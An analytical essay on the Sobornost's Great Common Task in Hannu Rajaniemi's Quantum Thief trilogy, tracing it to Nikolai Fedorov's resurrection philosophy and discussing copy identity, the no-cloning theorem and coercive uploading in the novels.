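# The Great Common Task in Hannu Rajaniemi's Quantum Thief Trilogy: Resurrecting the Dead as Uploads

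## The novels and Fedorov's original Common Task

The Great Common Task is the central project of the Sobornost, a civilisation in three science fiction novels by Hannu Rajaniemi. The Sobornost consists of uploads, which are minds copied from human brains and run as software. It aims to end death and bring back everyone who has ever died, also as software. Rajaniemi took the name and the aim from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian who argued that the living have a duty to use science to bring the dead back to life. Much of the trouble in the books starts because the Sobornost makes copies of people, whereas Fedorov wanted to resurrect their bodies.

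### The Solar System of the novels

Rajaniemi, a Finnish writer born in 1978, published *The Quantum Thief* in 2010, *The Fractal Prince* in 2012 and *The Causal Angel* in 2014, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu*. The novels tell one story, set centuries after people learned to upload minds, and Rajaniemi explains very little of it as he goes. In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, the essayist Gwern reports finishing the books "too confused to write a proper review" and making sense of them only on a second reading.

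Rajaniemi calls an uploaded mind a gogol, after Nikolai Gogol, whose novel *Dead Souls* follows a man who buys dead serfs still listed as living on the tax rolls. The name fits because a gogol, like a serf, can be owned, and whoever holds one can copy it, edit it and put it to work.

In all three novels the Sobornost rules the inner Solar System. Its trillions of gogols live in guberniyas, enormous computers named after the provinces of the Russian Empire. The Founders, a few people who uploaded themselves early and then made many copies of themselves, rule over the gogols. A Founder's copies form a copyclan, and a copy's rank depends on how close it is to the original. Because anyone able to copy a mind can also forge one, a Founder's copy proves its identity with a Founder code, a defining memory. Gwern thinks these memories hold what each Founder wants most, which is the defeat of death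 for Matjek Chen and the return of her lover, the thief Jean le Flambeur, for Joséphine Pellegrini.

The Sobornost's rivals are the zoku, descendants of clans that once formed in online games. Quantum states held in "jewels" bind the members of a zoku together, and quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. Rajaniemi based the first book's title on this rule. In an interview excerpted in Tachyon Publications' *Locus interviews Hannu Rajaniemi*, he recalled wondering what a gentleman thief could steal in a society without scarcity, and settling on the one kind of information that nobody can copy. According to Gwern, the Sobornost refuses quantum technology because it wants only what it can copy and so preserve forever. Both sides have reason to fear dragons, which are self-improving artificial intelligences without consciousness that their makers can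 barely contain.

*The Quantum Thief* opens with le Flambeur in the Dilemma Prison, where copies of him repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Mieli, a warrior who serves Pellegrini, breaks one copy out and takes him to the Oubliette, a moving city on Mars where an earlier le Flambeur hid his memories. Its citizens use time as money. When their time runs out, their minds serve the city for a term in machine bodies, as the Quiet, before returning to flesh. Citizens guard their privacy with elaborate cryptography, partly against pirates who would upload them by force. Rajaniemi told the magazine SciFiNow in 2010 that he had wanted to imagine a society that designed its technology around privacy.

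*The Fractal Prince* moves much of the action to Sirr, the last human city on Earth. In *The Causal Angel*, everyone seeks the Kaminari jewel, which can rewrite the laws of physics. Gwern reads the ending as leaving the Sobornost in its own universe without quantum effects, where it can continue the Great Common Task undisturbed.

### Fedorov's argument

Fedorov dated the idea to 1851, when he was about twenty-two. He was the illegitimate son of a prince, taught history and geography in provincial schools, and from 1869 worked as a librarian in Moscow, mostly at the Rumyantsev Museum. Medzibrodszky (2014) writes in *N. F. Fedorov’s Place in Russian Intellectual History* that he gave his salary to the poor and used a sack of his own notes as a pillow. Dostoevsky and the philosopher Vladimir Solovyov took his ideas seriously; Tolstoy admired him but could never accept them. Fedorov published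 almost nothing. He thought writers borrow nearly everything from earlier generations and have no business claiming it as property. After he died in 1903, two disciples, Nikolai Peterson and Vladimir Kozhevnikov, pieced his drafts together as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, so the text readers know is partly their work. They published it in two volumes and printed "Not to be sold" on the cover of the first.

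Fedorov argues that people believe everybody must die only because everybody so far has. This is an induction, he says, and no number of dead fathers obliges their sons to accept death unconditionally. He calls death, in Medzibrodszky's translation, "a condition which depends on causes", and holds that a human being without it would still be human. The causes he names are hunger and disease, which he traces to human dependence on nature, a blind force that does harm without intent because no mind directs it. This much is hard to fault, but the argument has two gaps that Fedorov passes over. Death could have causes that nobody is able to remove, and preventing future deaths is a different problem from undoing past ones. Medzibrodszky observes that Fedorov never considered that nature might prove too strong for human reason.

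Fedorov argues that ending death is not enough, because the living also owe their ancestors resurrection. He relies on the Russian word *dolg*, which means both debt and duty. People owe their lives to their parents, and having children does not settle the debt, because birth "is passing on the debt – not repaying it". They can repay it in kind only by giving their parents life again, and since every generation owes the same, the duty extends back to the first human beings. An immortal generation that left its ancestors dead would have repaid none of it. One can object that parents give life rather than lend it, and that people rarely think they must return a gift in kind. Fedorov's stronger argument is probably the one from grief, which he calls a true "world sorrow". All people lose their parents, and in his view no conscious being can make peace with the loss.

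This is also why Fedorov attacked progress, which most educated Europeans of his day praised. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) quotes him describing progress as a kind of generational egoism that makes fathers the accused and their sons the judges. He wrote that "progress is true hell" and that the human task is to lead its victims out.

Fedorov's main essay, whose title runs to several lines, is written as a note from the unlearned to the learned and sets out to explain the "unbrotherly", unkindred and therefore unpeaceful state of the world. The theme went back to his childhood. In a fragment that Kozhevnikov found among his papers, Fedorov recalls seeing the black bread that peasants ate in a famine year, hearing that people shoot each other in war, and learning that even kin can be strangers. As an adult, he found the same estrangement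 in class division, in the city's dominance over the village, and in an industrial economy that drove peasants off the land where their ancestors lay buried. Chepurin and Dubilet also quote his remark that a society which needs surveillance, coercion and punishment has not grown up.

Fedorov wanted to unite people through a shared task concerning their dead, the one thing all people share. He modeled this union on the Holy Trinity, in which the persons are neither divided nor merged. In the English translation excerpted in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he insists that union "does not absorb but exalts each individual". The plan is circular, because people can master nature only once they are united, but they will unite only around a common task, which is the mastery of nature. In *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* (the Russian text of the main essay), Fedorov tries to escape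 this circle by presenting resurrection as a duty that children owe their parents. Resurrection divides believers from doubters when it is treated as a dogma, but he thought both could start work on it as a duty.

Fedorov called this work the regulation of nature. Chepurin and Dubilet place the essay in the context of the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, and his first targets were similar problems, namely weather, hunger and epidemics. When a volcano devastated Martinique in 1902, Fedorov blamed the island's devastation on what scientists did not yet know about volcanoes. His ambitions extended beyond the Earth. Sarah Young (2013), in *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected*, quotes him claiming for humanity everything nature now controls, "including the courses of celestial bodies, and the composition of matter".

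With that power people would rebuild the dead. In March 1878 Dostoevsky wrote to Peterson to ask whether Fedorov meant this literally, with real bodies. He did, and his main essay grew out of his attempt to answer. Decay scatters the particles of the dead, so research teams would have to travel to the Moon, the planets and beyond to collect them. One problem with this plan is that the same atom may have belonged to many people. Fedorov also wanted to expand into space because the Earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived. The resurrected would settle other worlds, perhaps in synthesised bodies suited to conditions that would kill a human being now. Both births and deaths would cease.

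The young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later the founder of Russian rocket theory, knew Fedorov from the library, and popular writers often trace the Soviet space programme to their acquaintance. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, is wary of this literature. Later writers gave the name Cosmism to Fedorov and a loose group of Russian thinkers after him, and Medzibrodszky too finds the label new and vague.

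### "Resurrection without transfiguration"

Prince Evgenii Trubetskoy, a philosopher and follower of Solovyov, raised the most damaging religious objection in 1913, during a dispute with Peterson in a Moscow philosophy journal. Christian doctrine promises that God will raise the dead and change them. Fedorov, Trubetskoy wrote, dreamed of "resurrection without transfiguration", a purely human act that would return people as they were when they died. The objection does not depend on Christian belief. If Fedorov is right that the world is unbrotherly, then a technique that restores everyone exactly as they were would also restore the murderers and the feuds.

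Fedorov's two editors, Peterson and Kozhevnikov, gave different answers. In a long letter that July, Peterson agreed that Fedorov had thought transfiguration unnecessary and saw nothing wrong with that. Trubetskoy replied that between Fedorov and the Gospel he would choose the Gospel. Kozhevnikov wrote to Peterson in August that he would do the same if forced to choose, but he blamed Peterson for forcing the choice and proposed reading Fedorov by the spirit instead of the letter. The modern editors of the correspondence disagree with Peterson and treat his answer as his own invention.

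Kozhevnikov's reading has some support, since Fedorov expected the resurrected to live in altered bodies and thought that people who had worked together to raise their parents would no longer be strangers. That reply applies better to the living than to the dead, who would have done none of the work. It also leaves out God's part, an omission that troubled the theologian Pavel Florensky. According to Kozhevnikov, Florensky said that if chemistry and physics alone raised the dead, he would turn away in horror from such a triumph of materialism. Rajaniemi's Sobornost attempts roughly that kind of resurrection, by computation.

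### From the Slavophiles to the Sobornost

The Sobornost's name predates Fedorov's project and comes from other writers. In Russian, a *sobor* is a cathedral or a church council or gathering. Two mid-nineteenth-century Slavophiles, Aleksey Khomyakov and Ivan Kireyevsky, based an ideal of Russian life on the word and contrasted it with Western individualism. *Sobornost* came to mean a unity that people enter freely, out of love for the same things, while remaining distinct persons. The philosopher Nikolai Lossky later defined it in nearly those terms. Kireyevsky included the dead in this unity, since he believed that Christians past and present formed a single living assembly. Fedorov's union of the living with their resurrected ancestors would make that assembly physically real.

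Rajaniemi gives the name Sobornost to an empire of copies under a few rulers. SciFiNow's 2010 interview, *Hannu Rajaniemi*, describes it as "a Stalinist transhuman upload collective". The phrase is the interviewer's, and nothing in the article shows that Rajaniemi supplied it. Stalinism is a strange match for Fedorov, whose work disappeared from view under Stalin, but Sergei Prozorov, in a 2016 study, placed him partly among the forerunners of Stalinism, as a thinker who wanted to remake life according to an idea. Chepurin and Dubilet reject this, because Fedorov refused to put the living ahead of the dead and condemned any order that sacrifices one generation to the next. Their reading of Fedorov seems better, but people who adopted his goal and had the power to pursue it would not necessarily share his scruples.

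Most of what is known about how Rajaniemi came across these ideas comes from Gwern, who asked him. Rajaniemi remembered learning of Cosmism from blog posts in the mid-2000s, such as one by Nader Elhefnawy that drew on a translated essay by the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. He later read about it in John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission*, which came out in 2011, too late to influence *The Quantum Thief*. He also recalled discussing Cosmism with the novelist Charles Stross, a fellow member of Writers' Bloc, the Edinburgh writing group Rajaniemi joined as a doctoral student.

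Elhefnawy's article *Resurrecting Nikolai Fedorov*, written in those years for The Space Review, gives an idea of what such a reader would have found. It quotes Berdyaev and describes the search for ancestral particles. It also compares Fedorov's ideas with Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people will upload themselves into computers and the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a vast intelligence at the end of time will simulate everyone who ever lived. The comparison makes it a short step from raising bodies to running copies of people, though it would be a guess to say that Rajaniemi got the idea from this article.

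### Stross's claim about transhumanism

Stross went on to make a much larger claim in a blog post that Boing Boing (2011) reported on 2 July of that year. He presented Fedorov as a distant ancestor of transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology. A LessWrong discussion of the post, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, quotes him as calling Fedorov's writings "one of the taproots of Extropian thought". The Extropians were the transhumanists who gathered in California around 1990. Stross closed by asking whether transhumanism was a secular theory or an offshoot of Russian Orthodoxy, and whether the answer should affect anyone's view of its validity.

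Gwern thinks Western transhumanism did not descend from Fedorov's ideas. Hardly anything by Fedorov existed in English before a selection appeared in 1990, and its translators, who reviewed his influence, mention none in the West. Gwern finds no trace of him in the work of Robert Ettinger, who launched the idea of freezing the dead for later revival, or of J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, the British scientists whose speculations fed the transhumanist movement. The Extropians' mailing list briefly discussed a Berdyaev essay on Fedorov in the early 2000s, but the Extropians' ideas were long settled by then. Gwern adds that Stross argues only from the order of events and offers no evidence that anyone in the West knew of Fedorov or cared about him.

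The case is strong, if slightly overstated. e-flux's *No Man's Space* notes that Berdyaev's books had brought fragments of Fedorov's thought to the West for decades, and that two full studies of him came out in the late 1970s. An early Extropian could have read one, but until someone names an Extropian who did, independent invention is more likely. Even The New Atlantis, whose writer is unsympathetic to transhumanism, doubted that Stross had found a real influence. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, by contrast, traces the movement's origin to Fedorov and reports that many transhumanists regard him as their founding saint. That may well be true of them now, but they could have adopted him long after forming their beliefs.

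Several LessWrong commenters objected more to the inference than to the history. One pointed out that Pythagoras was a vegetarian, and nobody concludes from this that geometers must give up meat. A religious ancestor would count against transhumanism only if modern transhumanists had kept one of his specific errors.

Rajaniemi does not share Stross's theory. According to Gwern, he treats Cosmism as a much later influence on transhumanism, and the novels use it because it is foreign. It gives the Sobornost its own morality, which readers who know Californian transhumanism will not recognise at once.

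## The argument for the Great Common Task, and whether a copy is the person

The Founders assert pieces of the Sobornost's morality, usually to someone they want something from, but no character in the trilogy sets it out as an argument. The pieces can be reconstructed as four premises, though the numbering and wording are not Rajaniemi's.

1. Death must end for everyone, including the people who have already died.
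2. A person survives in any faithful copy of their mind.
3. So minds must move to hardware that allows copying.
4. No cost to the living outweighs this.

If all four claims hold, the Sobornost is permitted to upload everyone and use up as many minds as the work takes. The third claim does not quite follow from the second. If people survive in copies, copying is one way to save them. It is the only way if everything without a backup eventually perishes, as the Sobornost assumes. Over a long enough time, that assumption is hard to dispute.

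### The premises in the novels

The first premise comes from Matjek Chen. Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage from *The Fractal Prince* on what the Great Common Task requires, including a new universe inside the guberniyas "where all those who died can live again". Readers trace Chen's hatred of death to his childhood but disagree about what happened. Gwern says that Chen livestreamed his father's assassination. A fan essay, *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* (2015), says that he watched strangers die in recordings called "beemes", though its author is unsure whether this is the memory in Chen's Founder code.

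Chen found death unfair even before his trauma. In *The Causal Angel*, Rajaniemi (2014) introduces a copy of him made at the age of four. The boy has just finished C. S. Lewis's *The Last Battle*, a children's book that ends with most of its heroes dead. "They can't just all die! It's not fair!" he tells le Flambeur, and then he asks whether the two of them are dead as well.

Joséphine Pellegrini supplies the second premise. Near the start of *The Quantum Thief* (2010), Mieli comes back from the Dilemma Prison unsure whether she or someone else was in it. A copy of Pellegrini touches her cheek, adjusts something in her mind, and tells her that one day she will stop worrying about who is who and realise "that they are all you". Mieli nearly cries with relief, but Pellegrini has edited her mind without answering her question.

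The passage Reimer quotes contains the third premise. It also includes a demand for "the eradication of quantum filth", where "quantum filth" is the Sobornost's term for whatever it cannot copy. A reviewer of *The Fractal Prince* on Worlds Without End thinks the goal is to upload all of humanity to conquer death, but acknowledges that this is an interpretation.

For the fourth, the fan essay quotes a line from the novels saying that Chen will "sacrifice every Sobornost gogol, every conscious mind in the System". He has already let his dragons devour the Earth. According to the essay, he wanted to stop anyone else from getting his childhood copy. Demographers estimate that a little over a hundred billion humans have ever been born, whereas the Sobornost runs trillions of gogols. If every gogol counts as a person, Chen is prepared to kill many times more people than have ever died. He could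 reply that a thousand copies of one mind are one person, or that the Sobornost will restore everybody afterwards. Both replies depend on the second premise, the second reply also depends on the plan working, and neither addresses the pain.

Pellegrini doesn't seem to believe all of this herself. According to the fan essay, she laughs at Chen in *The Fractal Prince* for becoming "a slave to our own convenient fictions". The word "our" suggests that the Founders invented at least part of the doctrine because it was useful, and that Chen came to believe it. By the same account, Pellegrini was the last original Founder to leave Earth, clung to a body crippled by age, and avoids any break in her own consciousness. She preaches the second premise to Mieli but won't stake her own life on it, though her hypocrisy doesn't make the premise false.

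### How the Task differs from Fedorov's

Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead in the flesh, and some of his modern followers think computers will help. According to the encyclopedia Filosofia, Svetlana Semenova regards computing as a stage on the way to resurrection, because rebuilding whole human beings will take an immense quantity of information. For her, the data are a means of bringing back the person, whereas the Sobornost thinks the data, once running, are the person. The difference matters because the same file can run twice, while only one body can be rebuilt from a person's original particles.

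The two projects also differ in who does the work and why. Fedorov gave the task to all the living, as a debt to their parents. If Gwern is right about the assassination, Chen also acts as a son, unable to accept his father's death. But he pursues the task by conquest. In *The Causal Angel*, refugees crowd the routes out of the inner Solar System because Earth's destruction has convinced them that the Sobornost has begun "a campaign of active assimilation".

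Fedorov's resurrection was also for everybody on the same terms, regardless of ethnicity, religion, gender or class, among other things. A speaker in a conversation published by e-flux considers this its most important feature. The Sobornost also promises life to everyone, but it ranks them, and it builds its gogols to honour and obey higher-ranking copies. Rajaniemi calls this deference *xiao*, the Chinese word for filial piety, which in Fedorov's plan meant children bringing their parents back to life.

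### One person copied twice

Suppose the Sobornost scans a woman named Vera, destroying her brain, and then starts two gogols from the file. When they start, they share every memory and intention, and each is certain of being Vera. One goes to a warship and the other to an archive. A year later, the first has seen friends die and wants the war to end, while the second has learned a dead language and hardly thinks about the war. According to the fan essay, copies in the novels diverge much faster than this, since even exact copies in the same surroundings stay synchronized for only a few seconds.

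If the soldier is Vera and the archivist is Vera, then the soldier is the archivist, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But they are not the same person, since the Sobornost could delete one and leave the other running. So at least one of them is not Vera. Yet both came from the same file in the same way, and nothing about either one gives it a better claim to be her.

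Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discussed a case with the same structure, in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. He could not be identical to both of the resulting people, but he thought it absurd to call the result death, since he would have survived with either half alone. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future continues one's memories, intentions and character, not that this person is identical to oneself. More than one person can continue them.

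Parfit's view saves part of the second premise. If he is right, Monday's Vera has what she should care about in both gogols, so she has little reason to fear the scan. But his view doesn't reassure the soldier a year later. If the Sobornost deletes her because the archivist still exists, nobody carries on the year she has lived since the scan. Pellegrini's "they are all you" conflates the claim that each copy continues the original with the claim that the copies are all the same person as each other. Parfit's argument supports the first claim, but the example of Vera refutes the second, which the Sobornost needs to justify treating copies as expendable.

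Some philosophers would reject the first claim as well. Eric Olson holds that a person is a living animal, and scanning an animal's brain does not move the animal into a guberniya. Fedorov would probably have agreed with Olson, since he insisted on bodily resurrection.

Rajaniemi treats the point comically in *The Quantum Thief*. Once le Flambeur is out of prison, Mieli tells him that several million copies of him are still inside. He says he has reformed and will not steal for her. She replies that she will have to fetch another copy, and asks the ship to throw him out. He gives in at once, although he would have had nothing to lose if he really were all of his copies.

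### Copyclans and Founder codes

The Founders face the problem on a huge scale, with so many copies that their surnames have become common nouns, as in "a chen" or "a pellegrini". Goldschlager (2012), in *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy*, explains that a Founder's copies branch off at intervals and carry more or less of the key memories depending on their tasks. Goldschlager thinks the Founders have practically become hiveminds and are comfortable with it. The fan essay, however, describes copies of one Founder ending up on opposite sides of a conflict and killing each other.

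*Xiao* keeps the lower copies obedient, and the Founder code identifies who is entitled to be obeyed. The code also works like an administrator's password. In *The Causal Angel*, when the young Chen fills a simulated bookshop with snow, le Flambeur turns to a Founder code to repair it. A copy that has branched too many times from the original loses the code.

Gwern argues that the codes work because each one records what its Founder most wants, so it can be used to test whether a copy still wants it. Anyone who wants the same thing, and always will, can stand in for the Founder because they will act as the Founder would. Gwern offers this as a solution to a security problem, not as a theory of personal identity. It would fail as one, because two strangers who both want to abolish death are still two people, and someone who stops wanting to abolish it is still the same person.

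Even as a security measure, it severely restricts the Founders. A Founder who changes stops being recognisable, so Chen has to go on hating death for as long as he exists, and Pellegrini has to go on wanting le Flambeur. Gwern quotes Rajaniemi making a similar point in 2010 about Arsène Lupin, the fictional gentleman thief on whom he modelled le Flambeur. Lupin breaks every law but is still "imprisoned by some higher order of rules, rules of identity". Rajaniemi later said that Gwern's review "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy", so this reading is presumably close to what he intended.

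People interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans actually want, have written little else about the books, and most of it concerns identity, not whether the Task would be right. Gwern says it helps to know Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, but doesn't elaborate. Reimer noticed the same influence in a review of *The Causal Angel*. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed, quicker thinkers and closer to their own ideals. A Founder code is nearly the opposite, because Yudkowsky expected people's wants to improve as they learned more, while a Founder holds on to a wish formed at the worst moment of their life.

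On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, one reader contrasted the Founders with the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who is content to become a different person over a very long life as long as he endorses every step. The reader wasn't sure this was enough, because they had endorsed every step since their youth and still become someone their younger self would have found horrifying. So the Founders' fear of change isn't silly, although freezing a single wish is a crude way to deal with it.

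### The zoku's objection

The zoku reject the second premise on physical grounds. According to Gwern, a zoku member's identity is a set of quantum states that nobody can duplicate. Reimer writes that the zoku locate a person's identity in values and in relationships with the rest of the zoku.

The physics is sound. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published the no-cloning theorem in 1982, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a machine copies two distinguishable states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, so that |0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. A quantum system can also be in a superposition of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine has to act on each part separately, and the result is

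a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two true copies would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which multiplies out to

a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions are equal only if a or b is zero, so the machine fails on every superposition. Someone who already knew a and b could prepare the state again, but measuring an unknown state to find them disturbs it. In the interview that Tachyon Publications excerpts, Rajaniemi says that anyone who tries to duplicate an unknown state ends up destroying it. A state can be moved, however, and in *The Causal Angel* the zoku can send a person through a "Realmgate" as quantum information. If being Vera means having Vera's exact quantum state, the Sobornost has never copied anybody.

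But a mind may not depend on such quantum states. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons need about a thousandth of a second to fire. Defenders of quantum theories of consciousness dispute his figures, but a simpler argument doesn't depend on them. The exact quantum state of a brain changes every time an air molecule hits the body, so nobody could survive even one breath if survival required preserving that state.

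Uploading in the novels does not preserve the brain's quantum state. A chapter of *The Quantum Thief*, reprinted in Tuulik's *Teadusliku fantastika tunnused ja ulmeterminite tõlkimine* (2016), describes an old technique that records how neurons fire under laser light and trains a program to reproduce the patterns. A zoku could answer that the resulting gogol is a different mind. That may be so, but the no-cloning theorem cannot show it.

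The zoku also weaken their own case by keeping backups. The fan essay points out that they restore members who die, and that in *The Quantum Thief* the detective Isidore finds his zoku girlfriend, Pixil, not quite the same after she is restored. If her zoku accepts the restored Pixil as Pixil, it accepts that an imperfect copy can be the same person.

### Rebuilding the dead from records

Even if the second premise is true of people whose brains the Sobornost has scanned, most of the dead left no brain to scan. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) considers whether a superintelligence could rebuild someone from what remains, such as medical images, DNA, video, writings and other people's memories. He thinks it might get a long way, because human brains share much of their structure. An optimist about uploading would compare the result to waking from a long coma, and a pessimist would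 call it a copy of someone who is still dead. Chalmers observes that rebuilding a person from a brain scan differs from ordinary uploading mainly in the delay, so anyone who accepts one should be inclined to accept the other.

The Sobornost's harder problem is missing information. A farmer who died five thousand years ago may have left only a tooth and a broken pot, and countless different minds are consistent with those remains. Picking one of them produces a believable ancient farmer but not a faithful copy of anybody. The Founders called the hsien-kus try to narrow the choice by simulating history until the simulation fits the evidence, but according to the fan essay, their simulations stop short of the quantum level and could not produce exact duplicates.

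Rajaniemi drew on a theory that might help a little. In *Author Interview*, he tells Jewell about Douglas Hofstadter's idea that consciousness spreads beyond the brain because people build versions of one another in their heads. On that view, a widow carries a very rough copy of her husband, but only until she dies.

### The Kaminari jewel and the end of the trilogy

Chen's solution is to change the laws of physics. Reimer suspects that the law Chen wants to get rid of is the no-cloning theorem. If so, Chen accepts that the zoku are right about this universe and intends to replace it.

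He needs the Kaminari jewel to do so. The Kaminari were a zoku who left the jewel behind when they vanished from the universe. It can open the "Planck locks", which keep everyone from computing at the smallest scale of space and time. Goldschlager compares it to a philosopher's stone that would end death by defeating entropy, but says it is unclear how. The complaint is fair, because physical laws that allowed perfect copying from now on would not by themselves recover the minds already lost.

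In *The Fractal Prince*, as Goldschlager tells it, Chen has the jewel but cannot use it because it works only for the pure of heart, so he wants the copy of himself from before he learned to hate death. Chen's copyclan ranks its members by closeness to the original, and no surviving chen is closer to the child Matjek than this copy. Yet the fan essay points out that the boy's parents had him copied before the event that made Chen who he is. The copy would therefore have no Founder code to give, and the copyclan could not recognise him, even though he is the only Chen who might be able to open the jewel.

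*The Causal Angel* then shifts to the All-Defector, a creature from the Dilemma Prison that takes on the appearance of its opponents and always betrays them. It plans to use the jewel to overwrite all other universes before one of them overwrites this one. The shift disappointed Reimer, who would have preferred the Great Common Task to remain the main story. According to the fan essay, the All-Defector promises to retain the information of everyone it absorbs, so that it could complete the Task as well as the Sobornost could. The essay's author doubts its word. If it is telling the truth, then by the second premise everyone it absorbs would survive inside it. Most people would want more than that from survival. At the least, they would want somebody to run the copy and let it live a life of its own.

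Le Flambeur defeats the All-Defector, and Mieli opens the jewel. Readers disagree about what happens next. If Gwern is right that the Sobornost ends up in a universe without quantum effects, Chen's side gets the physics it wanted. The fan essay leaves open whether the jewel alters the existing universe or starts a new one, and quotes Mieli's line from the epilogue, "They have a Universe of their own now". It also reports that other reviewers think the zoku left for a new universe while the Sobornost stayed in the old one, with untamed dragons loose. In that case the Sobornost still lives under the physical laws it hated and is in more danger than before.

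The dead have not returned by the end of either account. In Gwern's version, the zoku's objection at least doesn't apply, because everything in a classical universe can be copied, but two copies of Vera would still grow different over time.

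## Uploading by force and the labour of gogols

The Sobornost means to save everyone, including the many people who reject it. The Great Common Task therefore depends on coercive uploading, which means copying people's minds without their free and informed consent. This can involve three wrongs. The first is theft, where someone copies a mind without asking. The second is getting consent by lying to people or exploiting their desperation. The third is forced labour after the upload, which would be wrong even if the person had gladly agreed to the scan.

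### Gogol pirates and the black box

Gogol pirates steal minds. In a chapter of *The Quantum Thief* that Tuulik reprints, the young detective Isidore investigates the death of Marc Deveraux, a famous chocolatier in the Oubliette. Pirates usually befriend a victim first, then collect scraps of the cryptographic keys that protect the victim's privacy until they have enough to crack the mind by brute force. Deveraux's keys did not work, so his attacker resorted to the cruder laser technique from before the Collapse, the catastrophe that ruined Earth's economy.

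1. A virus infects the brain and gives the neurons a gene that makes them sensitive to yellow light.
2. Optical fibres enter the skull through tiny holes a few centimetres apart, and lasers stimulate the brain through them for hours.
3. The attacker records which neurons fire in response.
4. A computer adjusts a mathematical function until it turns the same stimulation into the same firing.

The function is a "black box" because it only has to reproduce the brain's outputs for given inputs. The attacker does not need to understand how the brain produces them.

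Light-sensitive neurons exist, and neuroscientists have controlled them with light since 2005. But the proteins they borrow from archaea, the microbes that supply Rajaniemi's gene, switch neurons off instead of making them fire. The last step is harder to believe, because a few hours of stimulation would draw out only some of a brain's possible responses, and a memory the lasers never stirred might be missing from the copy. Real emulation is at a much earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain. In a companion paper, Eric Wang and colleagues fitted an artificial neural network to recordings from mice, and it predicted how neurons in the visual cortex would respond to new videos.

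The upload killed Deveraux. The Oubliette normally restores its dead from stored memories, but the upload had scrambled his, and the man who woke in the new body screamed, thrashed and died again. The pirates stole Deveraux's mind to put it to work. According to Isidore, the Sobornost always wants specialised minds and is obsessed with taste and smell.

The culprit is his teenage daughter, Élodie, who did it for her boyfriend Sebastian. Sebastian is a pirate and is himself an edited gogol, copied from the Founder Anton Vasilev. Élodie encoded her father's mind in the crystals of a chocolate dress so that Sebastian could buy it and ship it to the Sobornost. Isidore tells her that Sebastian's love for her is someone else's emotion, which the Sobornost put into him.

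### Parents who said yes

In an interlude in *The Quantum Thief*, Xuexue, another citizen of the Oubliette, remembers recruiting children on Earth for the Iridescent Gateway of Heaven, an upload camp in the Ordos Desert. She approached parents in distress, for instance after a natural disaster, and persuaded them to hand over their children. The camp put the children through harsh training and then uploaded them.

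The parents agreed, but a recruiter who arrives just after a disaster is relying on it to persuade them. They were also consenting on their child's behalf. Parents can do that for an operation their child needs, but saving her life would not have required training her, which suggests that the camp had other purposes.

Matjek Chen's parents also had their child uploaded. In Rajaniemi's *The Causal Angel*, they take their sick four-year-old to an upload insurance company, which stores a copy of him in a *jannah*, a private vir where he can play on a beach. This is about as benign as uploading a child could be. Yet centuries later, his parents are long dead and only le Flambeur's conscience protects him. When the boy begins asking whether he is dead, le Flambeur considers winding his mind back a few days so that he will forget the question. He decides against it because he doesn't want to turn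 the boy into "an edited gogol like me".

Drones eventually raided the camp in the Ordos, possibly on Chen's orders. Xuexue uploaded herself because she was afraid of dying, and her consent was no freer than that of the parents she had recruited. She became a prisoner gogol on Mars and later a citizen.

### The Cry of Wrath and the trade in souls

The Sobornost's largest attempt at theft was the Cry of Wrath, when it tried to upload every mind on Earth at once. According to a fan guide, *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur*, wildcode stopped it. Wildcode is runaway nanotechnology that fills the desert around the city of Sirr and attacks whatever it meets, including people. The reviewer on Worlds Without End thinks wildcode is the only thing that saves the city's inhabitants. The inhabitants wear protective Seals to survive it.

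After the failure, the two sides agreed to the Cry of Wrath Accords, which require the Sobornost to buy its gogols from the mutalibun, Sirr's soul hunters. Each hunter grows up with their mind linked to a jinn, a bodiless mind, which lets them find old jannahs in the desert. These hold the minds of people who, like Chen's parents, had paid for insurance against death. The hunters dig up the minds and sell them.

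The Accords were a great improvement on the Cry of Wrath for the living people of Sirr, but did nothing for the gogols, who have no say in their sale. In *The Fractal Prince*, the politician Cassar Gomelez wants to amend the Accords so that Sobornost machines can harvest the desert themselves. A guerrilla movement of jinn, the only party to the dispute who could themselves be captured and shipped, responds by attacking the trains that carry captured souls.

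### Why the machines run on people

In the novels, a civilisation that can build computers the size of planets still needs human skills such as chocolate-making. Gwern explains that pushing machine intelligence as far as it will go produces a dragon, which gives up every human value in pursuit of power and growth. Like nuclear weapons, dragons are too powerful to use except as a last resort. All the factions therefore avoid building anything that could become one, and rely on humanlike minds and ordinary software. Gwern also finds a hint that the Sobornost has not conquered the Solar System partly because containing its existing dragons takes so much effort.

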